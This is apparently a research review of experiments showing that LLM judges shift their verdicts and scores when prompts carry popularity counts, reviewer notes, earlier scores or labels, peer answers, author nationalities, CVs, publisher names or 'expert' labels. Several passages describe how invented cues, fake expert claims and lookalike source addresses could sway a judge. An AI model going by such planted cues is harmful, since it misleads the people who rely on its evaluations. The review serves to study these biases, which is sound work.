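Perplexity and Cloudflare built Perplexity Decider and Clef from Qwen3.8-27B, yet these two models changed more than four times as many verdicts as Qwen itself. The cause may be the extra training for decisions, the lack of a written explanation before the verdict, or the different form of the request, but the experiment can't separate these. A developer who replaces an LLM judge with a cheaper model built from it therefore can't assume that popularity will affect the new judge's verdicts in the same way.

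Counting changed verdicts misses some of the effect. Across most of the tests, pooled, cues flipped 30% of the verdicts that a decision model gave with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those it gave with a probability above 0.9. When a verdict starts with a high probability, a cue can shift the probability towards the majority's answer without changing the verdict. The claimed majority raised the probability of the answer it backed by 0.10 for the median decision model and by 0.26 for Clef. This shift would affect a program that uses the probability as a score, even where the verdict stays the same.

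### Reviewer percentages beside a single answer

Scores can show smaller shifts in a model's judgement than a choice between two answers can. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models grade answers from 1 to 10. A pool of six models supplied the answers to 4,500 questions, 500 from each of nine benchmarks in subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. Xu and colleagues added a bracketed note about earlier reviewers after each answer, leaving the answer itself unchanged. In one example, the favourable note is "92% of reviewers found this helpful" and the unfavourable one is "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful".

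The researchers tested six other kinds of cue in the same way, including the length of the answer and a claim that someone had revised it. On average across all seven kinds, the unfavourable versions lowered every judge's scores, by amounts ranging from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. The favourable versions raised scores by an average of only 0.02 to 0.24 points, and that average includes only the five kinds that raised scores at all, which excludes reviewer notes.

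The separate results for reviewer notes come from one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Two notes about revision serve as a useful comparison.

| Note after the answer | Mean score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.84 | |
| Most earlier reviewers approved | 5.38 | −0.46 |
| Most earlier reviewers disapproved | 4.28 | −1.56 |
| Carefully revised and professionally refined | 6.61 | +0.77 |
| Raw AI output that no human has reviewed | 5.27 | −0.57 |

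Disapproval from reviewers had a larger effect than any other cue in the study. The drop ranged from 1.03 points on medical questions to 2.46 on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions. It was 1.38 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. A sensible judge would instead rely more on other people for the hard questions.

To check whether the drop might be a reasonable use of evidence, Xu and colleagues gave three computer science graduates 250 pairs of answers, each with an original and a version with a reviewer note. The graduates' average rating was 2.97 on a scale where 3 means equal quality, and Xu and colleagues concluded that the model overreacts to the notes. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because the graduates saw both versions and could notice that the wording was the same, while the model graded each version alone. People who saw only one version might also have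 marked it down for a bad review.

Other features of the experiment are better evidence of overreaction. The percentages were invented, and most of the questions have a definite right answer that a competent reader can check. No amount of trust in the reviewers explains why a judge would lower its score after learning that most of them approved.

### Why praise might lower a score

The favourable note lowered the average score on all nine benchmarks, by between 0.18 and 0.78 points, so the drop is probably not due to chance. Scores also had plenty of room to rise, because Xu and colleagues told the judge that only exceptional answers deserve 7 or more, which brought typical scores down from about 8.5 to about 5.5.

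On average, the two reviewer notes lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 1.01 points. The score was 0.55 points above the average for the two notes when the note was favourable, and 0.55 below it when the note was unfavourable. The model therefore distinguishes good reviews from bad ones, by 1.10 points, but it seems to take off about a point whenever there is a reviewer note. The one-point estimate assumes that the two notes are equally strong in opposite directions, which is only roughly true.

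The judge might lower the score because it treats the note as irrelevant material in the answer it is grading. A general penalty for bracketed notes or for self-praise can't fully explain the result, because the note about careful revision raised the score by 0.77.

A claim about reviewers may be less believable than a claim about revision. Anyone can revise an answer, but it would be odd for many reviewers to have rated a three-sentence reply to a multiple-choice question. The judge may treat the claim as an attempt to influence the grade. Mentioning reviewers and ratings may also make the judge more critical, perhaps because reviews in its training text often list faults. The instruction to reserve high scores for exceptional answers could strengthen either reaction.

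A neutral note, such as "Reviewers have read this response", would help decide between these explanations. If it also lowered the score by about a point, the mention of reviewers would be responsible. Moving the note out of the answer into a separate field would show whether the judge was grading the note as part of the text.

The placement of the cue may also explain why praise helped an answer in the experiment by Lukassen and colleagues. All eight decision models and the five 2026 LLMs chose an answer more often after learning that a majority preferred it, with increases of 1 to 9 percentage points for the LLMs. The sentence about the majority came after both answers, so any penalty for the sentence itself would apply to both, and only its support for one answer could affect the verdict.

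### An earlier score in the prompt

A popularity cue can also be a grade. Programs that ask a model to improve a draft until it passes often keep the last score in the prompt, where the next judge can read it. This risks anchoring, in which a number seen earlier influences a later numerical judgement. In the best-known demonstration (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimated the share of African countries in the United Nations. The typical estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

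Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested eight models on 20 fixed texts, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. The models scored each text from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance. The prompt contained no metadata in the baseline condition and described the text as a revision in another. In the full condition, it also gave an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a "prior score" drawn at random between 0 and 3.99. The researchers kept the prior score below 4 because an accepted text would not be resubmitted. About 185,000 of the 192,000 requests produced a usable score.

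The table compares the full condition with the baseline.

| Model | Score shift (95% interval) | Change in share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 (−1.139 to −0.245) | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 (−0.457 to −0.361) | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 (−0.326 to −0.221) | −4.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 (−0.298 to −0.208) | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 (−0.324 to −0.150) | −8.9 points |
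| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 (−0.130 to −0.001) | −5.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 (−0.050 to −0.001) | +0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 (−0.054 to +0.038) | +4.2 points |

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average, though two of them only slightly. The two increases in acceptance could be due to chance. A small drop in score can still cause a text near the pass mark to be rejected. Gemma-2-9B's scores fell by only 0.07 points, but its acceptance rate fell by 5.7 percentage points. Llama-3.2-3B's scores fell by more than three times as much, but its acceptance rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

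The average shift also varied with the kind of text. It was only −0.05 for code reviews, compared with −0.28 for creative writing, −0.32 for summaries and −0.34 for factual answers. There were five texts of each kind, so these differences may partly reflect the particular texts.

Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed its scores here, but it took 1.56 points off answers with bad reviews in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. GPT-4.1 was the steadiest of the seven judges in that experiment, but its scores fell by more points here than those of all but one of the eight models, even though the scale was half as long. A model's response to one popularity cue is evidently a poor guide to its response to another, so finding out how a judge treats karma requires testing that judge with karma.

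### Does the size of the earlier score matter?

If a judge averages its own reading with the earlier score, a prior score of 1.0 should lower its new score more than a prior score of 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested for this pattern in GPT-4.1, using a story on which the metadata had a strong effect. The average score was 5.00 in the baseline, 4.80 when the prompt described the story as a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt included the attempt number and prior score.

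Kapetanovic and colleagues also examined the probabilities the model assigned to the first digit of its score. In the baseline, it gave a 5 a probability of 93% and a 4 a probability of 7%. In the full condition, the probability of a 4 rounded to 100%, and this hardly varied between prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. They call this a threshold-like pattern, in which the presence of the metadata matters much more than the number in it. Of three Llama models, the smallest partly repeated the pattern and the other two barely responded to the metadata.

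However, the first digit is a coarse measure. An average of 4.36 means the model gave scores with decimals, so a low prior score could have lowered a 4.5 to a 4.2 without changing the first digit.

For a second text, a summary, GPT-4.1's score did depend on the prior score, rising by 0.27 points for each extra point. Its average score was 4.25 without metadata and 3.82 with it. A weighted average of the prior score and the model's own score would produce a similar drop. The four prior scores in the test had a mean of about 2.48, so giving them a weight of 0.27 and the model's score without metadata a weight of 0.73 would produce an average of 3.77, which is 0.05 below the observed figure.

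The evidence for a threshold comes mainly from one model and one story, and the result for the summary fits ordinary anchoring better. Both results are consistent with a mixture of effects, in which some texts lose points because the prompt mentions an earlier attempt and others because the earlier score was low.

The design can't fully separate these influences, because the full condition adds both an attempt number and the prior score. The phrase "Attempt: 3" might lower a score on its own, since a text that has failed twice is probably not very good. Kapetanovic and colleagues say that separating the two effects would require a matched prompt with an irrelevant number.

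Another check tested whether scores fell only because they started near the top of the scale, with little room to rise. Among 60 combinations of model and text with a baseline average between 3.0 and 4.5, the score fell in 50, and the average shift was −0.23. The metadata evidently lowers scores even when they have room to rise. But every earlier score shown to the models was below 4, so the experiment can't show whether an earlier score of 4.9 would have raised their ratings.

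### An earlier verdict that was wrong

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 marketing messages from a company's compliance system. People had labelled each message as compliant, as drifting from what the campaign had declared, or as prohibited. An older model, Llama-3-8B, had already classified the messages, 219 of them correctly.

GPT-4.1 first re-examined the 222 messages that the older model had got wrong. Without metadata, it corrected 48 of them, or 21.6%. When the prompt included the older model's wrong label, it corrected 25, or 11.3%. It repeated the wrong label 181 times, compared with 146 without metadata.

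For the other 219 messages, Kapetanovic and colleagues invented a wrong earlier label. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% without metadata to 68.5% with the invented label. The model switched to the invented label on 17 of the 167 messages that it had classified correctly without metadata.

These figures show that an earlier verdict can stop a second judge from catching mistakes, and catching mistakes is often the reason for having a second judge. The prompts contained only wrong labels, so the figures don't show that the older model's labels made GPT-4.1 worse overall. In normal use, the prompts for those 219 messages would have contained correct labels, which would probably have helped.

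Rough estimates from the published percentages suggest that GPT-4.1, without metadata, labelled about 215 of the 441 messages correctly, and the older model about 219. The two models disagreed on 128 messages. GPT-4.1 was correct on about 48 of these, the older model on about 52, and neither on the remaining 28. A judge that sometimes deferred to the older label would therefore have lost little or no overall accuracy. But its labels would no longer have been independent, so a company comparing the two sets to find doubtful cases would have found fewer of them.

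### Does agreement mislead more than it corrects?

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested both true and false cues, so their experiment could show benefit as well as harm. They gave 2,500 multiple-choice questions to four small open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. Each model answered alone, then read the answers of six simulated peers and answered again. The peers gave answers such as "I go with (B)", without reasons. In one condition all six were right, and in another all six gave the same wrong answer. In the mixed condition, three were right and the other three each chose a different wrong answer.

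Qu and colleagues found that a model abandoned a right answer 15.6% of the time when its peers were split and 62.9% of the time when they all agreed on a wrong answer. It corrected a wrong answer 32.7% of the time when its peers were split and 51.5% of the time when they all agreed on the right one. Qu and colleagues concluded that agreement misleads models much more easily than it corrects them, since it raised harmful changes by 47 percentage points and beneficial ones by 19.

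Part of this difference comes from the choice of baseline. In the mixed condition, the right answer has three votes and no other answer has more than one. Mixed peers therefore already encourage a model to keep or adopt the right answer, and unanimous right peers can add less. Without the baseline, the figures are 62.9% and 51.5%, a much smaller gap.

Qu and colleagues mention another possible reason for the gap. The questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, and a bare answer may not be enough to show the model its mistake. In their follow-up analysis, models whose first answer was wrong switched to the peers' answer 56.8% of the time when all six peers gave a different wrong answer, and 51.5% of the time when all six gave the right one. On questions they can't answer themselves, the models seem to follow agreement about equally often whether it is right or wrong.

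The models differed widely in how often they followed their peers. Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its right answers when all the peers were wrong and corrected 98.2% of its wrong answers when they were all right, so it nearly always copied the group. Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18.4% of its right answers and corrected 5.0% of its wrong ones, so it seldom followed wrong peers mostly because it seldom changed its answer at all.

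A judge that follows any unanimous crowd benefits if the crowd is usually right about the cases the judge finds hard. On the Quayside Forum, the benefit would therefore again depend on how good the voters' judgement is.

### From these cues to "karma: 212"

None of the five experiments showed a model a real forum post with a vote total above it. The table compares the design features that matter most when applying the results to that case.

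| Experiment | Content of the cue | Truth of the cue | Room for the verdict to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | A majority prefers one answer | Invented | The verdict flips or stays |
| Lukassen and colleagues | 60 to 90% prefer one answer | Invented, and always backs the worse answer | The verdict flips or stays, but probabilities show smaller shifts |
| Xu and colleagues | Most reviewers approved or disapproved | Invented, whatever the quality of the answer | Up or down from about 5.8 out of 10 |
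| Kapetanovic and colleagues, scores | An earlier score below 4 out of 5 | Random | Mostly down |
| Kapetanovic and colleagues, labels | An earlier classification | Always wrong | To either of two other labels |
| Qu and colleagues | Six peers' answers | Right, wrong or mixed | Right answers can only be lost, wrong ones can improve |

A line such as "karma: 212" is harder to interpret than these cues. An earlier score of 2.1 is on the judge's own scale, so the judge can drift towards it, but 212 has no obvious place on a scale from 1 to 10. A claim that 96% of reviewers approved is clearly favourable, whereas 212 karma might be exceptional on one forum and ordinary on another. The judge has to know the forum to tell which, and can only guess for an unfamiliar site like the Quayside Forum.

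Karma scores are normally genuine, so a model that responds to them may be using real evidence. These experiments can show that a model responds to popularity, but not whether it gives real votes a sensible weight.

The finding that praise lowers scores is particularly hard to apply to karma, because it comes from one small model and from a note inside the answer. Karma usually appears in the page header with the date and the author's name, where it looks less like an attempt to influence the grade. If a karma line lowered every post's score by one point, the posts' ranking would stay the same, though they would be at a disadvantage against posts from a site without votes. The difference in score between posts with high and low counts matters more for the ranking, and the corresponding difference for the reviewer notes was 1.10 points in the expected direction.

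Low vote counts are probably more concerning than high ones. Xu and colleagues found that unfavourable cues lowered scores far more than favourable cues raised them, in all seven judges. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that scores dropped after low earlier scores in most of the judges they tested. By analogy, showing a model that a new post has −4 karma may lower its score more than showing 212 karma raises a popular post's score. This bias would be unfortunate because a low count often comes from very few votes.

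The choice of models also limits what these experiments can show about current judges. Only Lukassen and colleagues tested models from 2026, and those models chose between two answers. The newest models that gave scores were from 2025. A model that rarely changes its choice because of a majority could still add or subtract half a point when it grades a single post.

A paired test on Lindqvist's post should therefore include a negative karma count. It could also use the control that Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend, which is to put an irrelevant number in the same place. If "post no. 212" changed the score as much as "karma: 212", the judge would be reacting to the number or the extra line rather than to the votes.

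## Experiments that change the stated author or source

Lindqvist's post comes with an author's name and a site's name as well as a vote count. Researchers test how these names affect a model's judgement by changing only the author or publisher named in the prompt.

### A nationality in the prompt

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (*Science Advances*, November 2025), Germani and Spitale tested OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral, and DeepSeek Reasoner from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, such as vaccine mandates and the war in Ukraine. Each then rated how far it agreed with all 4,800 statements under ten conditions. One condition named no author. The other nine attributed the statement to a person, to a person from China, France or the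 US, to an unspecified LLM, or to one of the four models by name.

Average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and judge when the prompt named no author. Agreement fell in all four models when the prompt attributed the statement to "a person from China". The drop was largest for DeepSeek Reasoner, at 6.2 percentage points across all topics.

About half of that drop comes from Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza, three topics that make up an eighth of the statements. Across these three, DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by 24.4 points, compared with 14.2 for Grok 2, 4.5 for Mistral and 2.6 for o3-mini. DeepSeek Reasoner's average drop on the other 21 topics works out at about 3.6 points. On Gaza alone, the Chinese label raised its agreement slightly.

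Scores for some individual statements changed much more. DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the stated author was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 gave 95% to a statement in favour of publicly funded universal healthcare when the stated author was a person and 0% when it was a person from the US, because the proposal didn't match the American system. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a press release about the study, mentions drops of up to 75%, an extreme rather than an average, on topics like Taiwan.

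Germani and Spitale suggest that the models judge a text from the viewpoint they associate with its stated author. If so, their judgements partly reflect whether that person would be likely to make the argument, rather than whether it is right. This would distort judgements most when the topic is tied to the author's identity. It would have little effect on an essay about hand-washing posters, even if a name such as Lindqvist suggested the author's nationality.

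Labels that only distinguished people from machines had tiny effects. Attributing a statement to an LLM lowered agreement by 0.3 to 0.9 points in three models and raised it by 0.6 in o3-mini. The experiment could hardly detect favourable effects, because agreement was already about 95% and had almost no room to rise. It also measured agreement rather than writing quality, and a good judge of writing can disagree with a well-argued post.

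### A first name in a filename

In the filename experiment, Popov used newer judges and asked them about the quality of the writing. Popov wrote the four documents without AI help: an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, a sample exam answer and part of a book. The plain filename was "Document", and the others added a name, as in "Document_from_Sergey". All the scores fell between 2.5 and 6.8 out of 10, so they could have risen or fallen.

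The table converts Popov's published comparisons into average shifts from the plain filename.

| Name in the filename | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey | +0.12 | +0.25 | +0.09 |
| Chen | +0.12 | +0.20 | +0.03 |
| The judge's own model family | −0.06 | +0.18 | −0.13 |
| The two rival model families | −0.02 | +0.28 | −0.18 |

Every judge gave higher scores on average when the filename included an ordinary first name, though the name Chen had almost no effect on Gemini's scores. GPT and Gemini gave lower scores when the filename credited an LLM. Sonnet's average score was the same for files credited to an LLM as for files credited to Sergey. Popov describes Sonnet as preferring documents with an LLM label, but that comparison groups the Sergey files with the unlabelled ones. Sonnet seems to add about a fifth of a point for any attribution. Similarly,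 GPT-4.1 marked down a story for having an earlier score, almost regardless of what that score was.

Scores for individual documents shifted more than these averages. Gemini scored the exam answer 0.24 points higher under Chen than under Sergey, and the book extract 0.35 points lower. The widest gap between two labels on one document was 0.39 points for GPT, 0.68 for Gemini and 0.85 for Sonnet. Sonnet's averages for its best and worst documents were only 1.9 points apart, so changing the filename could shift a score by almost half that difference. Four documents are too few to show how common such gaps are. Popov therefore ran a second study with 90 texts written by LLMs, and again found label effects that varied from text to text.

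In Popov's test with Sonnet and the exam answer, the label's effect also depended on how it reached the model. When Sonnet received the text and filename through OpenRouter, the Claude label raised the average score from 3.56 to 4.25. When another Claude model passed Sonnet the same text, the label barely changed the average (5.57 without it, 5.58 with it). When Sonnet opened an uploaded file, the label lowered the average from 4.77 to 4.49. This was an exploratory check on one document, but it suggests that developers should test a judge inside the program that will run it.

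Marioriyad and colleagues also report that judges favoured answers labelled as an expert's, followed by those labelled as coming from a human, an LLM and an unknown source. But the direction of a label's effect can depend on what the judge is scoring. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models reviewed proposals labelled as their own or as someone else's, and the label shifted feasibility scores in the opposite direction to its general effect. A developer therefore can't correct for author labels by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

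### Strong and weak CVs

*Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring* (Sajeva and Merialdo, 2026) tested whether models score an abstract differently when they see a CV for its author, which gives more information about competence than a name alone. Sajeva and Merialdo took 500 recent abstracts from five fields and had a small model write two fictional CVs for each first author, one impressive and one weak. Four models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Mixtral-8x7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024 or earlier) scored each abstract from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, first with the author's name alone and then with each CV. A separate test on 1,000 abstracts compared scores given without any author to scores given with a randomly assigned famous researcher from the same field.

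Weak CVs had the most consistent effect and lowered scores in every model except Llama3-8B. Famous names came next, and strong CVs had the smallest effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mixtral barely responded to a strong CV but were the most sensitive to a weak one. This matches the asymmetry Xu and colleagues found between unfavourable and favourable cues.

Part of this result may come from the way Sajeva and Merialdo selected abstracts. Because many abstracts already had the top mark on several criteria and couldn't go up, they used only the lowest-scoring tenth of abstracts for the detailed results on strong CVs and famous names, and only the highest-scoring tenth for weak CVs. An unusually low score may be partly an accident of the prompt, so almost any change to the prompt will tend to raise it. Unusually high scores will tend to fall for the same reason. This regression to the mean shifts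 scores in the same direction as the bias the researchers were looking for. They ran everything twice and got identical scores, but that only shows that the same prompt gives the same result.

The abstracts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lowest didn't gain significantly when a strong CV was added. They should have gained if regression to the mean were strong, so the model's reaction to weak CVs is harder to dismiss as a result of that effect. Comparing strong and weak CVs on the same abstracts would be more convincing, because both versions would add a CV to the prompt.

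The experiments with famous names lack a different control, an obscure name. Popov's judges gave higher scores to documents attributed to an unknown Sergey than to documents with no stated author. Some of a famous name's effect might therefore come from naming any author, and only a comparison with an obscure name could separate that from the effect of fame.

When a judge has only a short abstract, an author's record could help it predict whether the results will hold up, but not assess the spelling, which was one of the ten criteria. A good judge should need the record less when it can read the whole paper. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) tests this case by giving models the full paper with an author and affiliation, then counting how often the decision to accept or reject changes. Its comparisons between universities also change the authors' names, with American names for the Massachusetts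 Institute of Technology and Zimbabwean ones for Midlands State University, so a gap between those two could come from either the name or the university.

Sajeva and Merialdo cite earlier work in which prestigious authors got higher ratings even when the model had the full text. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), however, found that author identity had minimal effect on LLM reviews. The same LLMs missed errors, inflated their scores and described figures they had not received, so a small author effect doesn't show that a model read the paper well. If nearly every paper gets a high score, a prestigious name also has less room to raise it.

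### The name of the publisher

The site that publishes a text can influence a model's judgement as much as the author can. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) studied this in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, using news outlets, research venues and online shops as sources. They tested twelve models from six providers, most of them small models.

The researchers measured the model's direct preferences by having it choose between two sources, for example by asking which outlet has higher journalistic standards. They measured its indirect preferences by giving it two articles with the same meaning, each labelled with a different outlet's name, and asking which article was better. They then counted how often each source won across all its pairings. A model that judged only the content would pick each source about half the time.

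Larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences mostly agreed about which sources were best. Direct preferences were stronger than indirect ones, and for some models and sources the direct and indirect rankings didn't match well. Asking a model which sites it trusts therefore doesn't reliably predict how a site's name will affect its verdicts.

Many of the preferences were sensible. Models chose a paper labelled with the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy in 97% of its comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries.

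A small bias can produce high percentages like these, because the model has to choose between two texts of equal merit. Suppose a judge's score for an article varies between requests with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and a respected outlet's name adds 0.5 points out of 10. If two articles are equally good, the judge will pick the one from the respected outlet 88% of the time. If the other article is a full point better, the judge will pick the respected outlet's article only 12% of the time.

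Khan and colleagues also used real articles, which do differ in content. The articles covered 3,855 events and came from AllSides, a news aggregator that presents coverage of the same event from the left, centre and right. For each event, a model received one article of each kind and chose one. The researchers hid the outlets' names, showed them, or swapped them, so that a right-leaning article might carry the name of a left-leaning outlet.

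Showing the outlets' names changed the models' choices substantially, and most of the larger models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often. Right-leaning articles were chosen more often when they carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference. The smaller models chose more evenly among the outlets.

When researchers measure political bias, a model that keeps choosing left-leaning news may be responding more to the outlets' reputations than to the politics of the articles. Researchers can separate these explanations only by hiding or swapping the names. The experiment shows that an outlet's name can outweigh real differences in the text. It doesn't show that the models chose worse articles, since three professional reports of one event may be about equally good.

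The reason for the preferences is unclear. Khan and colleagues counted how often outlets appear with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten collections of training text, but the counts didn't explain the rankings. Fox News appears with the phrase more often than the BBC and CNN do, yet ranks far below them.

### Follower counts and journal rankings

A judge that doesn't recognise a source might still be influenced by its credentials. Khan and colleagues tested this by replacing sources' names with facts about them. One of these facts was the h5-index, a journal or conference's h-index calculated from its papers of the past five years. Every model favoured venues with a higher h5-index, both when asked directly and when choosing between papers.

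Some models preferred sources with more followers on the social network X, while others preferred sources with fewer. GPT-4.1 Mini appeared to favour smaller accounts when asked directly, but larger ones when it chose between articles. Wording could also matter, as models often treated an outlet's age differently from its founding year.

One possible explanation is that the h5-index has a single accepted meaning, whereas a large following may suggest reliability, celebrity or sensationalism. Karma is similarly ambiguous, so a high score may well raise one judge's rating of a text and lower another's.

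Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found a more consistent pattern. All thirteen open-weight models they tested tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. But these models judged which of two conflicting facts was correct, while those tested by Khan and colleagues judged which article had higher standards. A large audience may seem more relevant to whether a fact is correct than to an article's standards.

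### When two sources disagree

Schuster and colleagues gave each model two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables were identical except for one value, such as a date of birth, and both values were equally plausible. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much adding these sources changed the probability of each answer.

The models preferred a table with any source to one marked "No source available". Overall, they ranked government agencies highest, then newspapers, then individual people and social media users. Eleven of the thirteen models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The tables' content gave no basis for choosing between them, so using the source was reasonable. A national registry is probably more reliable about dates of birth than a stranger.

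Repetition had a less reasonable effect. The researchers set a government agency against social media users in three ways:

| Support for the social media claim | Average shift from the one-against-one case | Preferred claim |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 34 points | Social media |
| One user, with the table printed twice | 30 points | Social media |
| Two users, both named above a single table | 6 points | Government |

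A judge that weighed the evidence would do almost the opposite, because a second copy from the same user adds no evidence, while a second user might add some, even if both names appear above a single table. The models evidently responded mainly to the repeated text. Forum commenters often quote the post and each other, so a model that reads the whole page may give more credence to a factual claim in Lindqvist's post if two replies quote it, even if both dispute it. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't test quotation inside an argument.

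### Groups of experts

Among simple labels, "expert" has the strongest effects. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models 900 yes-or-no questions, then repeated them with a sentence saying that up to nine friends, experts or LLMs had all given the same answer. The stated answer was right half the time for each type of adviser. The table shows how often the models answered incorrectly when all nine advisers were wrong. The first column of figures gives the range of the four models' error rates without advice.

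| Type of question | Wrong without advice | Wrong after nine LLMs | Wrong after nine experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 10–12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 4–11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| Moral judgement | 13–38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

Friends had about as much influence as LLMs. In a second test, one human and one LLM gave opposite answers. The models changed their own answers in at most 13% of trials. When they did, and the human was labelled an expert, they moved towards the human in 81 to 95% of cases, depending on the type of question. When the human was labelled a friend, this fell to 28 to 40%.

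Deferring to experts can be reasonable. If a model is right 89% of the time on its own, the odds are about 8 to 1 that its answer is correct. One disagreeing expert who is right 90% of the time provides odds of 9 to 1 the other way, which makes the two answers about equally likely. If nine such experts disagreed, each having answered independently, the model would almost certainly be wrong. A model that treated the label as fully reliable should therefore have followed the experts far more often than these models did.

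The danger is that anyone can add an expert label. Bajaj and Tiganj invented their experts, and the models had no way to check. On a forum, an author can begin a post with "As an epidemiologist" and a commenter can claim that every specialist agrees. Deleting the author line doesn't remove such claims, since they are part of the text.

### Usernames and unfamiliar sites

The findings about famous researchers and major news outlets depend on the model recognising a name, so they don't carry over to Lindqvist, who is unknown to every model, or to the Quayside Forum. Popov's results are a closer match because Sergey and Chen are also unknown. These results suggest that a name on the post might shift its score by a tenth or a quarter of a point on average, though some posts might shift by more or in the other direction.

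The personal details that a username suggests probably have little effect on a model's decision about who is right. Schuster and colleagues found only weak effects from academic titles, gender and age, with most models slightly favouring women, older people and holders of titles. Accounts that looked like real names, such as @Joshua_Reyes, had no consistent advantage over accounts like @GrantedMortal7505. Such details can still strongly affect a model's judgement on other tasks, as nationality did when the topic was Taiwan. A user profile that lists jobs and degrees is closer to the CVs used by Sajeva and Merialdo, and an unimpressive one might hurt the user's credibility more than an impressive one would help it.

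A well-known source can lose its advantage when it is identified by an unfamiliar handle. In tests by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons that used its name, but in only 53% of those that used its X handle, @apfactcheck. Its website address worked about as well as its name. Models generally linked a source's different names and addresses when they looked alike, and Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit this with a lookalike address.

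An unknown forum's name can still reveal what kind of site it is. A model that ranks individuals below newspapers and government agencies may trust a factual claim less because it comes from a forum. Research on Amazon sellers, whose names models mostly don't know either, suggests that other metadata matters more when the name is unfamiliar. When Khan and colleagues had models choose between real offers for the same product, the models relied on prices and ratings, although the weight given to each varied between models. The most prominent number of this kind on the Quayside Forum is karma.

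LessWrong and the EA Forum have both been online for more than a decade, and people elsewhere on the web have praised and criticised them at length. A model may have learned a reputation for each site, as it has for newspapers, and may recognise the sites' most prolific authors. None of these experiments put a forum's name on a text, so the direction of any such effect is unknown.

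## Observations of agents and search tools working on real pages

The experiments so far mostly changed the metadata and kept the text the same. On real pages, metadata and text vary together. A post with 142 karma usually also differs from a post with 3 karma in its argument, subject and age, so a model that prefers the higher-karma post may not be influenced by its votes.

Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing otherwise similar items, and remove it by changing the metadata on real items. If they can do neither, they can show only a correlation.

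### Matching results from different sites

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. Each model worked as an agent, writing its own search query, reading up to ten web results, and either choosing the ones that suited the request or searching again. Each result had a title, some content and a web address, so the agent could tell which site it came from.

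An agent may often choose hotels from Booking.com because they fit the requests better or appear higher in the results, not because it favours the site. To allow for fit, Song and colleagues broke each request into requirements and had a separate LLM decide which ones each result met, without showing it addresses or site names. They treated two results from different sites as a matched pair if they appeared in the same list and met exactly the same requirements.

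To control for position, the researchers rotated each list. They showed the agent a list of ten results ten times, shifted by one place each time, so that every result occupied every place once. They could then check whether the agent chose hotel A when A was third, and hotel B when B was third. If it chose only A, A's site won the comparison. If it chose both or neither, they tied.

A site's average record in these comparisons would depend on its rivals, and a site that mostly met weak ones would look strong. Song and colleagues therefore fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a rating for each competitor from many pairwise contests, much as chess ratings do. A site's preference score converts its rating β into an expected difference in selection against an average site, whose rating is 0:

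score = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν·e^(β/2)).

ν reflects how often comparisons end in a tie. If ν is 4 and a site's rating is 1, its score is 0.17, so the agent should choose that site's results 17 percentage points more often than an average site's. A site counts as preferred if its rating is significantly above average, avoided if significantly below, and neutral otherwise.

Every model preferred some sites and avoided others in all three domains. For the four most common sites in each domain, 110 of the 144 combinations of model and site showed a significant preference or aversion. The median score was +15 points for preferences and −18 points for aversions. Preferences were largely the same across models. All 12 preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, another general retailer. Ten preferred Booking.com, while six avoided Expedia.

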